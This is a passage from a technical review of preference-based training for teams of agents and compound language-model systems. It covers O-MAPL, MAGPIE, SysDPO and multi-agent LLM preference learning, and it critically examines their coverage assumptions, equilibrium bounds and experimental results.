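The two-stage method did slightly worse than copying the preferred trajectories. This makes the lack of an imitation baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments more worrying, although the games and algorithms were different. O-MAPL, which learns Q directly, did better than both the two-stage method and imitation, and GPT-4o's labels raised its average to 38%. On the simulated robots, O-MAPL also beat the two-stage method, by 1,114 to 890 on one task and by smaller margins on the other two.

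O-MAPL needs only one team-wide label for each pair of trajectories. This suits a team with a single goal, but Bui and colleagues acknowledge that agents with partly conflicting goals would need a different approach.

### One evaluator for each agent

A person may find it hard to judge a whole team's behaviour at once. This is the reason for the separate evaluators in MAGPIE, the method described earlier that Mu and colleagues published in August 2026. Assuming that the evaluators share a common goal, the paper bounds what any agent could gain by deviating from an equilibrium of the game with the summed learned rewards:

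ε = 2n ε_r / (1 − γ)

Here n is the number of agents and ε_r is the largest error in any agent's learned reward. With three agents, γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, an agent could gain at most 6. This is small if each agent's reward lies between 0 and 1, because the team's total could then reach 300.

The equilibrium theorem requires comparisons that cover every state and joint action relevant to an agent's role. An agent's reward can depend on what all its teammates do, so this is closer to uniform coverage than to unilateral coverage. The theorem also assumes that the reward models' largest error, even in rare situations, shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons, which is stronger than what the paper proves. The finite-data result bounds only the average squared error by a term of order 1/√N, so the typical error shrinks as 1/N^(1/4). At that rate, halving the typical error takes 16 times as many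 comparisons instead of four.

MAGPIE regularly collects 300 new comparisons for each agent from recent play, rather than relying on a fixed dataset. It then updates the reward models and recalculates the rewards of stored experience. The agents therefore get feedback on their current behavior, but nothing ensures that this feedback covers every useful deviation.

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on Spread, Reference (a task where one agent tells another where to go) and a simulated production line for mobile phones. On the production line, three agents control successive stages and choose how fast to work. The team's reward rises by 0.5 for every finished phone, falls by 1 for every item that overflows a buffer and falls slightly for energy use. Each agent's labels came from a hand-written rule for its role. For example, the assembly agent's rule rewarded finished phones and penalised overflows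 at its own station or the next one.

The teams trained from preferences did about as well as teams trained on the true reward, except in Spread, where they learned more slowly and ended slightly lower. Their performance in Spread stayed close to that of the true-reward teams with up to six agents. But the evaluators' rules already included the team's goal, so the experiments test whether compatible feedback can be combined. Removing a term that discourages conflict between the agents' preferences made little difference, probably because the rules seldom conflicted.

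MAGPIE also beat two methods that use one label for the whole team. But when the agents' own labels disagreed, the researchers gave those methods a random label to imitate a person overwhelmed by the task, which made it easier for MAGPIE to win. A label based on the team's true return would have tested more fairly whether separate evaluators help.

### Training a system of models from its final output

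Language models pass text to one another, and developers can't calculate gradients through text as they can through the layers of a single network. People also tend to see only the system's final answer. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by modeling the system as a graph in which arrows show which outputs each model receives. Its method, SysDPO, extends Direct Preference Optimization to the whole graph.

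The probability of everything the system produces is the product of the individual models' probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, so a complete run s can be scored as

ρ(s) = Σₖ log [ pₖ(output k | its inputs) / pₖ,ref(output k | its inputs) ]

where the sum runs over the outputs and the denominator is the probability before training. The loss for a preferred run s_w and a rejected run s_l is

−log σ( β ρ(s_w) − β ρ(s_l) )

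Minimising this loss makes each model more likely to repeat what it did in the preferred run and less likely to repeat what it did in the rejected one. Training does not require differentiating through text, because each model's gradient involves only its own probabilities.

This assigns credit crudely. Suppose clinicians prefer a reply in which the checking agent corrected a poor draft. SysDPO trains the checker to repeat the correction, but also trains the drafter to repeat the poor draft. The mistake can average out if the data contain the same drafts with other checks. The main theorem therefore assumes that every combination of intermediate and final outputs can appear in the data. This amounts to uniform coverage, which no finite dataset of free text comes close to providing.

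The labels depend only on the final output, and the theorem assumes a reference that treats all outputs as equally likely. The theorem therefore also implies that the optimal system chooses its intermediate outputs at random and the final model ignores them. In practice, a draft is useful because the second model has limited abilities and starts from pretrained behaviour, and the theorem doesn't account for either.

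A second version of SysDPO works with ordinary preference datasets, which record only final answers. It generates a few likely drafts for each prompt and adds up the probability of reaching the recorded answer through each one. This improves credit assignment among the drafts. For example, if two drafts are equally likely but the preferred answer is three times as likely to follow from the first, the first draft gets 75% of the credit.

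The researchers tested the original version on a language model that writes captions and an image model that illustrates them. The models had to produce three images in which a quality such as brightness steadily increases. An automatic image scorer labeled 6,000 comparisons.

| System | Sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32% |
| Only the image model trained | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 65% |
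| Best of four attempts, no training | 67% |
| Both models trained | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from training the language model, although training both worked best. Choosing the best of four attempts did almost as well without any training, but it needs the scorer every time someone uses the system.

The second experiment used two small Qwen models, one to answer a question and the other to improve the answer. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on 193 prompts. The jointly trained pair beat the dataset's preferred answers 19.8% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a separately trained pair and 12.8% for a pair given only instructions. With so few prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points, so the lead over separate training could be chance. Against the instructed pair, the jointly trained pair won 66.4% of the time and the separately trained pair 57.3%, which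 is somewhat stronger evidence that joint training helps.

### Language-model teams that act in parallel

The models in SysDPO's experiments take turns. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) also studies pairs of agents that work at the same time without seeing each other's output. One agent might write a program's main function while the other writes a helper function. The paper compares a two-stage method, which fits a reward model first, with a direct method that uses the same kind of loss as SysDPO.

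It also compares ways of collecting data. In the offline version, the researchers collected 80 comparisons before training and kept the best 16. In the online version, they collected the same number over four rounds, using the latest agents each time. A third version also gave older comparisons less weight. The scores below are percentages for summarising posts, writing code, calling software functions and planning trips.

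| Training | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained single model | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Untrained pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Two-stage, offline | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| Two-stage, online | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |
| Two-stage, online, recent data favoured | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Direct, offline | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
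| Direct, online | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Direct, online, recent data favoured | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

With both methods, offline training made the pair perform worse than no training on three of the four tasks. Collecting new comparisons usually helped, and with the direct method it more than doubled the score on code. This fits the idea that a fixed dataset can miss what the agents later learn to do. The experiments do not test unilateral coverage, because the researchers varied when they collected the comparisons, not which deviations they included.

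Even the best pairs did worse on function calls and travel than an untrained single model of similar total size. However, they used fewer calls per agent, which was one reason for splitting the work.

The choice of behaviour to compare against also mattered. When the separate agents learned from comparisons with a larger model that could see everything and write both agents' parts, the two-stage method's score on code fell from 61% to 20%. Liu and colleagues attribute such drops to a gap between what the larger model can do and what the separate agents can achieve with less information.

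Among the paper's own preference methods, the best results on code (65.8%), function calls (48.3%) and travel (76.4%) came from having one larger model write both agents' parts. This setup avoids the problem of coordinating separate agents, and this report counts it as a single agent because one policy chooses the joint action.

These experiments also used information that human comparisons would not provide. Scoring formulas generated the labels, and the researchers used the winner's numerical score to decide which comparisons to keep. A developer who had only people's choices would know which run won, but not how good it was.

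### Equilibrium and coverage remain untested

No published experiment appears to train a team of language models on labels from human groups that disagree. None appears to measure such a team's Nash gap or test whether adding one-agent deviations to the team's data reduces that gap. The multiplayer preference training described earlier uses several language models, but they compete during training rather than work as a team.

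Research on related problems shows that such measurements are possible. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) studies agents that form groups among themselves and whose preferences must be learned from a fixed dataset. An outcome is Nash stable if no agent would gain by changing its own memberships. The paper proves how much the data must cover, then measures experimentally how close the learned outcomes are to the stability that its theorems guarantee.

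Full coverage may still be infeasible for language models. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that no dataset for a large game can cover a policy and all its unilateral deviations. Among solutions that look stable, its method favours those whose stability the data support most strongly. The idea is similar to surrogate minimisation, but instead of searching over all joint policies, the method searches gradually by training new strategies and adding them to a set.
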